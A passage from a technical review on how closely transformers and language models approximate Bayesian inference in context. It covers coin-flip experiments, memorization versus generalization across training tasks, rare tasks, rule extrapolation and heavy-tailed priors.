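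The noise in one bell-curve row has three times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, and so nine times the variance. With such a broad prior, the squared error of the exact posterior mean should be almost nine times as large at the higher noise level, but the Set Transformer's error did not grow. The exact posterior mean's error cannot be much above 1.56 at the higher noise level, so it should be no more than about 0.17 at the lower one. By this estimate, about nine tenths of the Set Transformer's error of 1.72 at the lower level is approximation error. Its coverage was still above 95%, so a large approximation error does not always come with overconfidence.

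Deep Sets improved little beyond about 50 training tasks, which suggests that its design or capacity was the limit. The Set Transformer needed more tasks but had a much lower error by 300.

A final experiment shows why the reference method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, also needs checking. For a distribution with eight separate peaks, the network's samples had a KL divergence of 0.273 from the true distribution, compared with 0.254 for the reference samples. Anyone who treated the reference samples as exact would have attributed some of their error to the network.

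### A parallel in human reasoning

Gershman (2022), in *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity*, applies similar reasoning to people. If the brain approximates Bayes' rule with a learned function of limited capacity, it must concentrate that capacity on the distributions it encounters most often. People should then reason well about familiar kinds of problems and make systematic errors on unfamiliar ones.

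One such error is neglect of base rates. Suppose a medical test detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If half of those tested have the disease, a positive result means a 90% chance of having it, and someone who ignores the base rate gets the same answer. If only 1% have the disease, the correct answer is 8.3%, and answering 90% adds 2.6 bits to the expected loss. But if only one problem in 500 has the 1% base rate and the rest have the 50% rate, ignoring base rates adds 0.005 bits to the average loss, so training does little to teach a learner to use them.

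Gershman describes a 2020 experiment in which Dasgupta and colleagues gave people repeated inference problems. When the evidence was usually informative and the base rates were not, people learned to ignore the base rates, and then made errors on test problems where base rates mattered. People trained on the reverse pattern answered the same test problems differently, making errors when the evidence mattered.

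Gershman also cites a 2017 study by Cohen and colleagues, in which people's answers to medical problems were much further from Bayes' rule when the stated numbers were implausible, such as a test with an 80% false positive rate. Limited capacity could explain this, but people may also have distrusted the numbers. Similarly, participants in the 2020 experiment may have concluded from experience that the stated base rates were not worth using. Their errors would then come from a prior that no longer fitted the test problems, which is closer to mismatch than to limited capacity.

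## Checking short and long contexts

Errors seem most likely in short contexts, because the prior matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose two Bayesians watch a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. One starts from the uniform mint's flat prior, Beta(1, 1). The other expects coins to be nearly fair and starts from Beta(10, 10), which puts 95% of its weight on biases between 0.29 and 0.71. Starting from a Beta(a, b) prior is like having already seen heads a times and tails b times, so the forecast probability of heads is (heads + a)/(flips + a + b).

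| Flips so far | Forecast from Beta(1, 1) | Forecast from Beta(10, 10) | Cost of using the second prior when the first is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads in 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.21 bits |
| 90 heads in 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.020 bits |
| 900 heads in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.0004 bits |

The second prior counts as 20 flips and the flat one as 2, so the second Bayesian needs ten times as many flips to reach the same forecast. Her forecast after 900 heads in 1,000 flips is exactly the same as the first Bayesian's after 90 heads in 100.

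But a trained network doesn't necessarily have the wrong prior. Every training sequence starts with an empty context, and half of those from the uniform mint begin with a head, whereas a particular sequence of 50 flips will almost never occur twice. So a network trained from scratch on the mint's coins gets far more practice on each short context than on each long one. A poor prior is more likely in language models, because they learn from text in which long records of coin flips are probably rare.

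### Language models at the start of a sequence

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and OLMoE. Most came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and one tuned to follow instructions. They gave each model 50 wordings of an unfinished sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and compared the probabilities of heads and tails as the next word.

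Every model favored heads when the prompt contained no flips. Adding a sentence that stated the coin's bias hardly changed this in the base models, which mostly still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. The instruction-tuned versions did slightly better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%. Including example flips in the prompt worked better than stating the bias. Three flips improved the forecasts markedly, and more flips improved them further, although some error remained after 100. Size made little difference in the Pythia family, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

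Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the deviation comes from poor priors rather than faulty updating. These priors may be partly mismatched. If people who write about coin flips mention heads more often than tails, the optimal predictor for ordinary text also favors heads.

How much models neglect a stated bias depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that raising a stated rate by 10 percentage points moved Llama 3.1 8B's next-word forecast by only 0.1 points, while the same rise in the share of heads among 64 listed flips moved it by 7.4 points. But when they asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, stated rates moved the answers of the three smallest models by at least half as much as they should have. The models could use the stated rate, but it barely changed the next-word forecast, which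 is what Gupta and colleagues measured.

### How much a long record counts

The evidence that updating is close to Bayesian comes from sequences of 100 flips, in which the coin landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. Gupta and colleagues fitted a Bayesian predictor with gradual forgetting to each model's forecasts. Before each flip, this predictor multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a factor γ, so a γ of 1 means perfect memory. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B to 0.91 for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B.

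This discount, which the paper calls slight, is severe over a long sequence because the discounted counts level off at a total of 1/(1 − γ), or about 11 flips for Mistral and 1.4 for Gemma. For a coin with a constant 90% chance of heads, Mistral's factor would leave the forecast off by about 6 percentage points on average, however long the sequence. An exact Bayesian's typical error would fall to about 1 point after 1,000 flips.

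These factors may not apply to a coin with a fixed bias, because the coin's bias changed halfway through the test and forgetting is a sensible response to change. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, repeated the exercise with dice and bell curves and again found factors below 1 for every model, but their sequences also changed halfway. They attribute most of the prediction error to poor priors and forgetting, but they measure that share against the true parameters, so it also includes context error.

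Li and colleagues instead measured memory by showing a model 64 flips, adding 16 new ones, and calculating from the change in its forecast how many new flips it treated the first 64 as equal to. An exact Bayesian would treat them as equal to 64. If half of the first 64 flips are heads and 12 of the 16 new ones are heads, the forecast should rise from 0.50 to 0.55. A model that treats the first 64 as only 20 flips would raise it to 0.61.

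Across nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the 64 flips counted as only 20 to 53 flips, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The record often counted for even less in next-word forecasts. In Llama 3.1 8B, it counted as 17 flips, and this number hardly grew once the record was longer than 32 flips. In Qwen3 8B, it counted as 3 to 7 flips at every length tested.

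Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers put the 16 new flips on the same line as the old ones, instead of on a line of their own, the new flips had no effect on Llama's next-word forecast. Yet the factor of 0.47 that Gupta and colleagues fitted to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B implies that the latest 16 flips should outweigh everything before them. A flip's influence evidently depends on the layout of the text as well as on the flip's age, so a single forgetting factor describes these models poorly.

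Reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the counts of heads and tails and then gave the 64 flips a weight of 58 to 67. Two proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, also gave the flips a weight near 64, although Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off.

Other tests also suggest that language models underuse long contexts. Chlon and colleagues measured the gaps for two Qwen2.5 models after 256 flips. By a rough calculation, a Bayesian who could use only about 30 or 50 of those flips would show the same gaps. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the evidence in a prompt as growing with the number of examples raised to a power below 1. If that power were one half, 100 examples would count as 10. But larger models' forecasts often became too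 extreme, rather than too cautious, in *BayesBench* (2026), which reveals one flip per conversation turn.

The same weakness may limit performance on practical tasks. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 8 to 512 improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini by only about 1.8%, while a model with additional training on in-context prediction gained over 15%. These figures are only suggestive, because nobody knows the optimal accuracy on such tasks, and a model that starts out better has less to gain.

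### Networks trained from scratch

Networks trained on a known mixture do well with little evidence. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), their error with no examples was within 0.21 of the optimal predictor's, which was about 50. When the prompt contained a precise description of the task, the optimal error fell to 0.49, while the networks' errors were between 0.67 and 0.71. The gap was about 0.2 or less in both cases, which is negligible relative to an error of 50 but large relative to one of 0.49.

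Joo and Klabjan found the same pattern when they counted examples. Their random curves were sums of waves with 1 to 10 frequencies, so a network had to infer both a curve's complexity and its shape. The optimal predictor averages over all ten levels of complexity. Joo and Klabjan trained a separate 12-layer transformer for each of nine combinations of signal and noise, for a million steps each, and ran 512 tests per combination.

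They then set accuracy targets at levels the networks had reached. For the easiest 30% of targets, the network needed on average at most 10% more examples than the optimal predictor. The excess grew to about 20% for targets at the 70% mark and 45% for the hardest ones. With few examples, simpler methods that settle on a single level of complexity did worse than the network, but they did better than it with many. In about a fifth of cases, the network missed demanding targets even with three times as many examples as the best of these methods.

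This can happen even if the gap never grows, because the network needs more examples to make up for the gap, and each example is less informative than the last. For the uniform mint, context error after n flips is about 0.72/n bits. Suppose a network's gap stays at 0.002 bits.

- To bring the sum of the two errors down to 0.02 bits, the optimal predictor needs 36 flips and the network needs 40, or 11% more.
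- To bring it down to 0.006 bits, they need 120 and 180 flips, so the network needs 50% more.
- The network can never bring it down to 0.002 bits.

Joo and Klabjan prove a general version. The network needs more examples than the optimal predictor to reach the target. The number of extra examples is at least roughly the number needed, from the point where the optimal predictor reaches the target, to provide as much new information about the next outcome as the network loses through the gap.

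They call the inefficiency intrinsic to in-context learning, but in their theorem they assume the gap has a floor rather than derive one. Their evidence for a floor is that the distance between the networks' predictions and the optimal ones stopped shrinking after a few examples. Larger networks and training contexts of up to 200 examples reduced this distance, but it still levelled off.

There is also evidence against an error floor that no amount of training could lower. *Diffusion Transformers Are Provably Optimal In-Context Generators* (Fu, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error of transformers that generate samples by gradually removing noise can fall with prompt length at the best possible rate, given enough capacity, training data and sampling steps. The required network may grow with the prompt, so a network of fixed size could still have a floor. But that floor can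 be very low, as in Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer networks, whose gap was about 0.002 bits after 1,024 symbols.

Unfamiliar context lengths explain only part of the inefficiency that Joo and Klabjan found. The longest training context had 50 examples, which was enough, on average, to reach the 60% mark. At that mark, the network already needed 10% to 20% more examples than the optimal predictor. The inefficiency therefore began within the training range, but the 45% figure comes mostly from contexts longer than any in training, and the gap rose sharply beyond 100 examples.

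### Beyond the trained length

*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) explains what one kind of transformer does with a context longer than those it was trained on. The transformer estimates many hidden rates at once, such as the accident rates of 512 drivers from one year's accident counts. The rates come from an unknown distribution, so the other drivers' counts help show whether a driver with three accidents is dangerous or was just unlucky.

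The transformer has no positional encoding, and every position can attend to every other. Because plain averaging discards the sample size, the estimate for one driver depends only on that driver's count and on the share of drivers with each count. A network that has learned the exact answer for n observations therefore treats a longer list as if it were a list of n observations with the same proportions. The resulting belief about the unknown distribution is

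posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α, with α = (training length)/(test length).

Statisticians call this an α-posterior. If the test context is ten times as long as the training contexts, α is 0.1 and each observation counts for a tenth of its proper weight.

Suppose a network of this kind were trained on sets of 100 flips from the uniform mint. It would treat 900 heads in 1,000 as 90 in 100 and forecast 0.892 instead of 0.899. The Bayesian with the Beta(10, 10) prior makes exactly the same forecast, because giving each flip a tenth of its weight has the same effect on the forecast as making the prior ten times as strong. The longer context still gives the network a more accurate proportion, but the network's implied posterior for the coin's bias is about three times too wide.

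The same property would cause overconfidence in contexts shorter than those in training, a case Cannella and colleagues do not analyze. The network would treat 4 heads in 4 flips as 100 heads in 100 and forecast 0.99 instead of 0.83. A start marker like the one D'Angelo and colleagues studied would let the network account for the context's length.

To test the theory, Cannella and colleagues trained transformers on mixtures with as few as two possible distributions of rates, for which they could compute every α-posterior. For each pair of training and test lengths, they found the α whose posterior best matched the network's output. This α was close to the training length divided by the test length, as predicted.

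The theory also implies that extra observations eventually stop helping, because the training length limits how far the guaranteed error can fall. In an experiment with a training length of 512, the error kept falling in longer contexts but showed signs of levelling off. Simulations in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) also show error falling steadily past the training length. This is compatible with a persistent gap, because context error falls whether or not the gap persists.

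The α-posterior result does not apply directly to language models, because they usually read text in order and receive information about position. Training length also cannot explain why the models that Li and colleagues tested give too little weight to 64 flips, because those models train on much longer contexts. Where training length is the problem, the obvious remedy is to train on longer contexts, but *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that this helped language models only up to a point, after which they did worse on inputs without a long context. The paper attributes this to models storing less information in their weights when they can draw on their context.

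### Plotting error against context length

Language models that answer without reasoning can fail in short contexts, where poor priors distort their first forecasts, and in long ones, where they give too little weight to the record. Networks trained from scratch on the test mixture are close to optimal in short contexts. Their errors matter mainly when a task requires high accuracy from a long context, especially one beyond the trained length.

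An average over all lengths would hide these differences. It is more useful to plot the gap against the number of observations, with both axes logarithmic and a vertical line at the longest training context. Total loss is a poor substitute, because it usually falls as the context grows even if the gap does not. The gap's slope can also help identify its cause. The table shows how three faults would affect an otherwise perfect predictor, averaged over the uniform mint.

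| Fault | Gap after 10 flips | Gap after 100 flips | Gap after 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) prior instead of the flat one | 0.092 bits | 0.013 bits | 0.0004 bits |
| Uses only every third flip | 0.069 bits | 0.013 bits | 0.0014 bits |
| Uses only the last 20 flips | 0 | 0.024 bits | 0.030 bits |

After 100 flips, the wrong prior and skipping flips produce the same gap, so a test at that length alone could not distinguish them. By 1,000 flips, the gap from the wrong prior is less than a third of the gap from skipping flips. A short memory does no harm at first, but the gap it later causes never goes away.

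With language models, researchers have to choose a reference prior. Plotting the gap for several priors shows how much this choice matters. After 4 heads in 4 flips, the forecasts from Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) differ by 25 percentage points, so an apparent error may only reflect the choice of prior. After 900 heads in 1,000 flips, they differ by less than one point, so a large error can't be due to the choice between them. It could still come from a prior that allows the coin to change partway through, so the prompt should state that every flip comes from the same coin.

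## Checking rare tasks and tasks outside the training mixture

Suppose a researcher has only a few tasks to train on, and every training sequence comes from one of four coins taken from the uniform mint, with biases 0.15, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90. The optimal predictor for this mixture infers which of the four coins produced the flips. After 5 heads in 32 flips, it assigns 99% probability to the 0.15 coin and gives heads a probability of 0.153. This is the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks. The generalizing predictor's prior covers every coin the mint could make, so it still gives heads a probability of 0.176.

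The difference is much larger on a new coin. If a coin of bias 0.75 lands heads 75 times in 100, the memorizing predictor assigns 99% probability to the 0.60 coin and gives a 0.604 chance of heads on the next flip, while the generalizing predictor gives 0.745. The memorizing predictor's expected loss on that flip is about 0.07 bits higher. A longer context won't reduce this gap, because the 0.60 coin fits such flips better than the other three.

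That extra loss is mismatch error, since no other predictor does better on the training mixture. A network that behaves like the generalizing predictor has some approximation error on the four training coins but does far better on new ones. So when there are few training tasks, a network can be more useful if it is not optimal on the training mixture.

### How many tasks a network needs

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, looked for the point where transformers switch from one predictor to the other. Each task was a list of eight coefficients. The researchers drew a fixed number of lists at random, trained a transformer on contexts of up to 16 noisy examples generated from those lists, and tested it on new lists.

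The memorizing predictor here averages the predictions of all the training lists. It gives each list a weight of exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance, 0.25. Increasing S by 2 makes the weight about 55 times smaller. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients directly from the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero.

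With up to about 64 training lists, the transformers matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new lists. With more, they did somewhat worse than the memorizing predictor on the training lists and much better on new ones. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, training on more sequences from the same lists moved the network's predictions away from ridge regression. Above the threshold, it moved them closer, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

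The transformer did better than the memorizing predictor even after Raventós and colleagues blurred the predictor's prior by putting a small bell curve around each training list, with the width that worked best on new lists. This is evidence against the explanation that the network had stored blurred copies of its tasks. The threshold also rose only about fourfold, from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁶ lists, when the number of coefficients went from 8 to 32. The number of lists needed to cover the space of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the network can't have relied on having a training list close to every new one.

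### Generalization that appears and then fades

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, used nearly the same regression problem but followed the networks throughout training. They trained a separate transformer for each number of tasks, from 2 to about a million.

| Tasks on the training list | Performance on new tasks during training |
|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | Never good |
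| 16 to 64 | Improves somewhat and stays there |
| 128 to 2,048 | Matches ridge regression, then gets worse |
| 4,096 or more | Matches ridge regression and stays there |

The networks in the third row ended up between the two predictors. Their loss on the training tasks stayed close to zero, so a researcher who watched only that loss would have missed the decline.

Gibson and colleagues found the same window in their networks trained on Markov chains. The time a network spent generalizing before it memorized grew roughly as 1/(K* − K)², where K is the number of chains and K* is the upper limit for memorizing, about 7,000. By this rule, a network trained on 6,000 chains would generalize for about four times as long as one trained on 5,000. Gibson and colleagues expect a network trained on more chains than the limit to generalize indefinitely, because it can't store and retrieve so many.

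### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading by treating training itself as Bayesian inference, with the two predictors as the hypotheses. In their model, the network's forecast is a weighted average of the two. The memorizing predictor's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

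η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

N is the number of training steps, and L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors on the training tasks. The first term measures how much better memorizing fits the training data, and it grows as training continues. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. The researchers estimated each by compressing the predictor's code and stored data and taking the smallest size. The memorizing predictor stores every training task, so K_M grows with the number of tasks. The researchers fitted the constants α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

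Early in training the complexity term dominates, and the network generalizes. The loss term later overtakes it, and the network memorizes. The two balance when η is zero, which happens after

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)) steps.

A longer list makes the memorizing predictor more complex. It also shrinks the difference in loss, because the two predictors' forecasts become more alike. If α is 0.5, and a longer list doubles the complexity term and halves the difference in loss, the crossover comes 16 times as late.

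Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three families of tasks:

- **Urns.** The network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next one.
- **Regression.** The set-up follows that of Raventós and colleagues.
- **Classification.** The network sees labelled items, then a noisy copy of one of them, and must give its label. It can recall the label from training or find it in the context.

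Across 72 combinations of network width, context length and task size, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' regression predictions. Its mean agreement with their classifications was 0.92, and its mean rank correlation with their urn forecasts was 0.97. These results are impressive for a formula with three fitted constants. But a rank correlation can't detect forecasts that are uniformly too extreme, and the comparisons used only sequences from the training tasks. The formula's accuracy is therefore less certain on new tasks, where the choice between the predictors matters most.

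Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the word "non-Bayesian" in the title of the 2023 study, since the generalizing predictor is Bayesian too, with a prior over the whole task family instead of the list of training tasks. The two papers also report different effects of longer training. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller networks four times as long and saw no shift in the threshold, which they took as evidence that the networks were not just underfitting. Wurgaft and colleagues found that their urn networks drifted slowly towards memorizing, even with many tasks. No finite experiment can fully settle whether generalization is permanent or would give way to memorizing with more training.

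Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, favour the underfitting explanation, in which a network that generalizes has not finished learning to memorize. They analysed kernel regression, a method with fixed features that learns simple patterns before complex ones. On the regression tasks, it first learned the average of the training lists, then a simple formula close to ridge regression, and only much later the details that distinguish one list from another.

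They also argue that what matters is how closely the tasks, taken together, resemble draws from a bell curve, not how many tasks there are. In one experiment, each task had three coefficients, and the researchers chose just four tasks, whose coefficients averaged zero and were spread equally in every direction. A network with essentially fixed features generalized almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not memorized them after a billion samples.

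The idea also held for transformers, which do learn their own features. Turnbull and Simon trained several on 256 tasks each and adjusted the tasks' kurtosis, a statistic that reflects how often extreme values occur. When the kurtosis exactly matched a bell curve's, the network generalized throughout training. With ordinary random tasks, the network began to memorize, and a smaller adjustment delayed this. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* also separates the diversity of tasks from their number, and finds a transition beyond which transformers generalize to the entire space of tasks. Reporting only the number of training tasks therefore omits much of what determines a network's behaviour on new ones.

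### When some training tasks are rare

Every task on these lists was equally common, which is unrealistic. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) instead uses 100,000 random binary sequences whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank. Over 200,000 training steps of 256 sequences each, the most common sequence appears about 4 million times and the least common about 42 times. The rarer half of the list makes up only 6% of the training data.

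Even the optimal predictor does badly on a rare task at first. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 training sequences come from a fair coin and one comes from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. After 9 heads in 10 flips of the rare coin, the optimal predictor assigns only a 4% probability to the rare coin and forecasts heads with probability 0.515. After 27 heads in 30 flips, the forecast is 0.894. The early error is context error, so a check on rare tasks must first subtract the optimal predictor's loss from the model's loss.

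A network that had never learned about the rare coin and always forecast 0.5 would be badly wrong after 30 flips, but its average loss over the whole mixture would exceed the optimum by only about 0.0005 bits per flip. The bound e/p on a rare regime's gap allows this.

Models do learn rare tasks late in training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports training runs that differed only in how often one added task appeared. The models learned more frequent tasks first, and larger models learned the rare ones much better than smaller models did. Only larger models that saw an addition task relatively often went from memorizing its training examples to solving new ones.

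The spacing of the examples mattered as well as their frequency. The researchers held the overall frequency fixed and added one example to every batch, ten every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every 100 batches. Models with longer gaps between examples had a higher loss on the task, so spreading rare examples evenly through the data may help.

Rarity can also encourage in-context learning. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) describes an earlier theory in which models rely on the context first because it is initially more accurate for rare classes than what they have stored in their weights. The paper offers a more general explanation, in which the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity changes during training.

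Another way to handle scarce data is to use data from more common cases. Older word-prediction programs blended the prediction from a long, rare phrase with the prediction from a shorter, more common one, and gave the rare phrase more weight the more often it had occurred. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026) argues that transformers do something similar. It also notes that, with enough training and capacity, a model may rely on the rare phrase alone. That could make the model overconfident. If a phrase occurred three times and the same word followed it each time, the word's raw frequency is 100%, but the uniform mint's rule would give 80%.

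### Common answers

A preference for common answers is not necessarily an error. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on curves built from waves, drawn in equal numbers from ten families. The first family contained only the lowest frequency, the second the lowest two, and so on, so the lowest frequency appeared in all ten families and the highest in only one. After two examples from a new curve, the network's implied curve leaned towards low frequencies, but after 21 it recovered the right ones. Training only on the family with all ten frequencies removed this preference, and training mostly on high frequencies reversed it. The networks performed about as well as the optimal predictor or strong substitutes for it, so the preference came from the training mixture, not the architecture.

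The same argument applies to language models. If a smudged word could be either "house" or "hoise", the common word is the better guess. Preferring common words causes errors when the prompt determines the answer. For example, a model decoding a simple cipher letter by letter may still replace a rare word with a common one. Reasoning could help by making the model write out the intermediate steps, as it led the models Li and colleagues tested to write out their counts of heads and tails. But coin flips are a familiar exercise, so that result is weak evidence about rare tasks.

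Rare tasks matter more if they become common in use. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove a guarantee for transformers trained on tasks of several levels of difficulty. As the context grows, the error falls at the best possible rate even if the test tasks follow a different distribution, as long as the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions stays within a fixed bound. This divergence is large when tasks that were rare in training are common in the test. If a task makes up a thousandth of training and a tenth of the test cases, the divergence is about 10. It rises to about 10,000 if the task made up only a millionth of training, and it is infinite if the task never occurred in training. The guarantee can therefore cover moderately rare tasks but not a kind of task that training left out. It also covers only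 the rate at which the error falls, so the error at any given context length could still be large.

### New families of functions

Panwar and colleagues also trained networks on some families of functions and tested them on families they had not seen. Each function took ten inputs and combined ten terms, such as x₁² or x₂x₇, out of 55 possible ones. Functions that used the same ten terms belonged to the same family, and there are about 29 billion such families. The networks were trained on between 10 and 5,000 of them.

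The optimal predictor for the training mixture assumes the function belongs to a family on the list. If the true function contains x₂x₇ and no listed family combines it with the other nine terms, this predictor cannot be exactly right, however many examples it is given. Networks trained on few families did badly on new ones. With more families, they approached the accuracy of ordinary least squares on all 55 terms, and eventually that of Lasso, which uses the same terms but assumes most have no effect. Their errors on training families and new families became almost identical.

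This improvement came with lower accuracy on the training families. The same trade-off appeared with the four coins, but here the network had to drop an assumption about the form of the function, not just its coefficients. The researchers compared these networks with one trained on all possible families, since the exact predictor required too much computation. The comparison shows that training on a limited list of families can nearly match training on all of them, but it doesn't show how close either comes to the optimum.

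### When sticking to Bayes' rule makes predictions worse

*Non-identifiable behaviour of meta-learned Bayesian inference* gives a simple case in which exact inference goes wrong. Half of the training sequences come from a coin of bias 2/3 and half from a coin of bias 1/3, and the test coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the 2/3 coin, and each tail halves them. After 100 flips of the test coin, heads will often lead or trail by about 10, which gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of one training coin or the other. The exact Bayesian is then almost certain of that coin, although the test coin is neither. Its forecast of about 2/3 or 1/3 has an expected log loss 0.085 bits per flip higher than the correct forecast of one half, which an even mixture of the two training coins would have given.

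With enough data, Bayes' rule puts nearly all the weight on the single best hypothesis on the list, or on one determined by chance if two are equally good. It doesn't produce the best mixture of hypotheses, because it is based on the assumption that one of them is true. When none is true, as with Feder and Urbanke's networks trained on pairs with a known code, more data can narrow the posterior without improving the forecast.

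A predictor that updates too little does better here. Suppose it counts each flip as a tenth of a flip, as Cannella and colleagues' theory predicts for networks in contexts ten times longer than any in training. A lead of 10 heads then gives odds of only 2 to 1, so the forecast is 0.556 and the extra loss falls to 0.009 bits. On a real 2/3 coin, updating this little adds about 0.003 bits of loss after 100 typical flips, which is worth accepting only if fair coins might turn up.

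Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, found in small experiments that transformers behave a little like this. On prompts from outside the training mixture, they were less prone than exact Bayesian inference to settle on a single component of the mixture. The paper suggests that this may help when the mixture is wrong. Training doesn't guarantee this behaviour, though. With the two coins above, about one training sequence in 4,500 has exactly 50 heads in its first 100 flips, and about one in 10²⁷ has exactly 500 in its first 1,000. The network's forecasts in such rare contexts have almost no effect on the training loss, so they depend on the network's design and on how it generalizes from other contexts.

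### Prompts that the training mixture rules out

A prompt with zero probability under the training mixture has no defined posterior, because Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero. For example, suppose every training sequence consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These sequences follow two rules, that the a's come first and that the numbers of a's and b's are equal. A prompt that begins with b breaks the first rule, so its probability is zero. A model could still follow the second rule by completing the sequence so that it has equal numbers of a's and b's. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, call this rule extrapolation and test it in several architectures.

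*Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of statistical explanations of language models, reports that on eight-symbol prompts that broke the pattern, transformers followed the remaining rule 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, while untrained models never did. Ujváry and colleagues likewise found that transformers could combine familiar rules in new ways where the posterior is undefined, and concluded that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this. A related abstract, *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, suggests that the models learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the mixture. That is still a hypothesis, and a model that fails more than half the time has at best learned such an algorithm imperfectly.

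*Position* also reports results for two models trained with an extra loss term, one to encourage rule extrapolation and one to discourage it. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the ordinary model but followed the rule at very different rates. Even a gap of zero on the training mixture therefore doesn't determine how a model behaves on prompts that break the rules, and researchers can find out only by testing such prompts.

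## Checking heavy-tailed tasks and outcomes

Storm strengths, prices and regression coefficients can exceed anything in a network's training data, unlike a coin's bias, which always lies between 0 and 1. How often this happens depends on how heavy the tails of their distributions are. The distribution of tasks in a training mixture can be heavy-tailed, as can the distribution of outcomes within a single task.

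Heavy-tailed forecasts can be correct even when every task is light-tailed. Suppose each task draws its values from a bell curve with its own unknown mean and variance. Four observations leave the variance very uncertain, so the posterior predictive distribution averages over narrow and wide bell curves. Under a standard vague prior, this average is a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails). Its density, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, is (2/π)/(1 + x²)², which falls far more slowly for large x than the e^(−x²/2) of a bell curve.

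An outcome more than 5 standard deviations from the mean has a probability of 0.0032 under this Student-t distribution, or about 1 in 300. Under a bell curve with the same variance, the probability is 0.0000006. The table shows what happens if outcomes follow the Student-t but a network forecasts the bell curve.

| Range around the mean | Outcomes outside it, by the bell curve | Outcomes actually outside it |
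|---|---|---|
| 1.96 standard deviations | 5% | 4.3% |
| 2.58 standard deviations | 1% | 2.1% |
| 3.29 standard deviations | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.32% |

The network would pass a check of its 95% ranges and look slightly underconfident. Its squared error would be the same as the optimal predictor's, because the two distributions have the same mean. Weather forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for exceeding every possible threshold. The network's CRPS would be less than 3% worse than the optimal predictor's, and almost none of that difference would come from thresholds more than 2 standard deviations from the mean.

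Using the bell curve worsens the log score by an average of 0.28 bits per outcome, and about half of this comes from the 0.3% of outcomes beyond 5 standard deviations. For a single outcome at 10 standard deviations, the score is 59 bits worse.

### Training on heavy-tailed tasks

A heavy-tailed prior shrinks extreme measurements less than a normal prior does. Suppose a coefficient has a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1, and a measurement with a noise standard deviation of 0.5 gives 10. A normal prior reduces the estimate to 8, because it shrinks every measurement by a fifth. A Student-t prior with 3 degrees of freedom reduces it only to about 9.9, because values near 10 are much less surprising under that prior.

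In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2026) study how such a prior affects a trained network. They divide the error on a new task into generalization error and task selection error. Generalization error is the difference between the network's average loss on new tasks from the mixture and its loss on the training tasks. Task selection error reflects how far the posterior is from the true task after the network has seen the context.

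Their theorem on generalization measures the heaviness of the tails with a moment condition: the average of ‖θ‖^q over the training mixture must be finite for some whole number q of at least 2. The largest q that works is 2 for a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, 4 for one with 5, and 9 for one with 10. Every q works for a bell curve. With N training tasks and sequences of length T, the generalization error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant multiple of

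R · L√T · (1 + A√T + BT) / √N,

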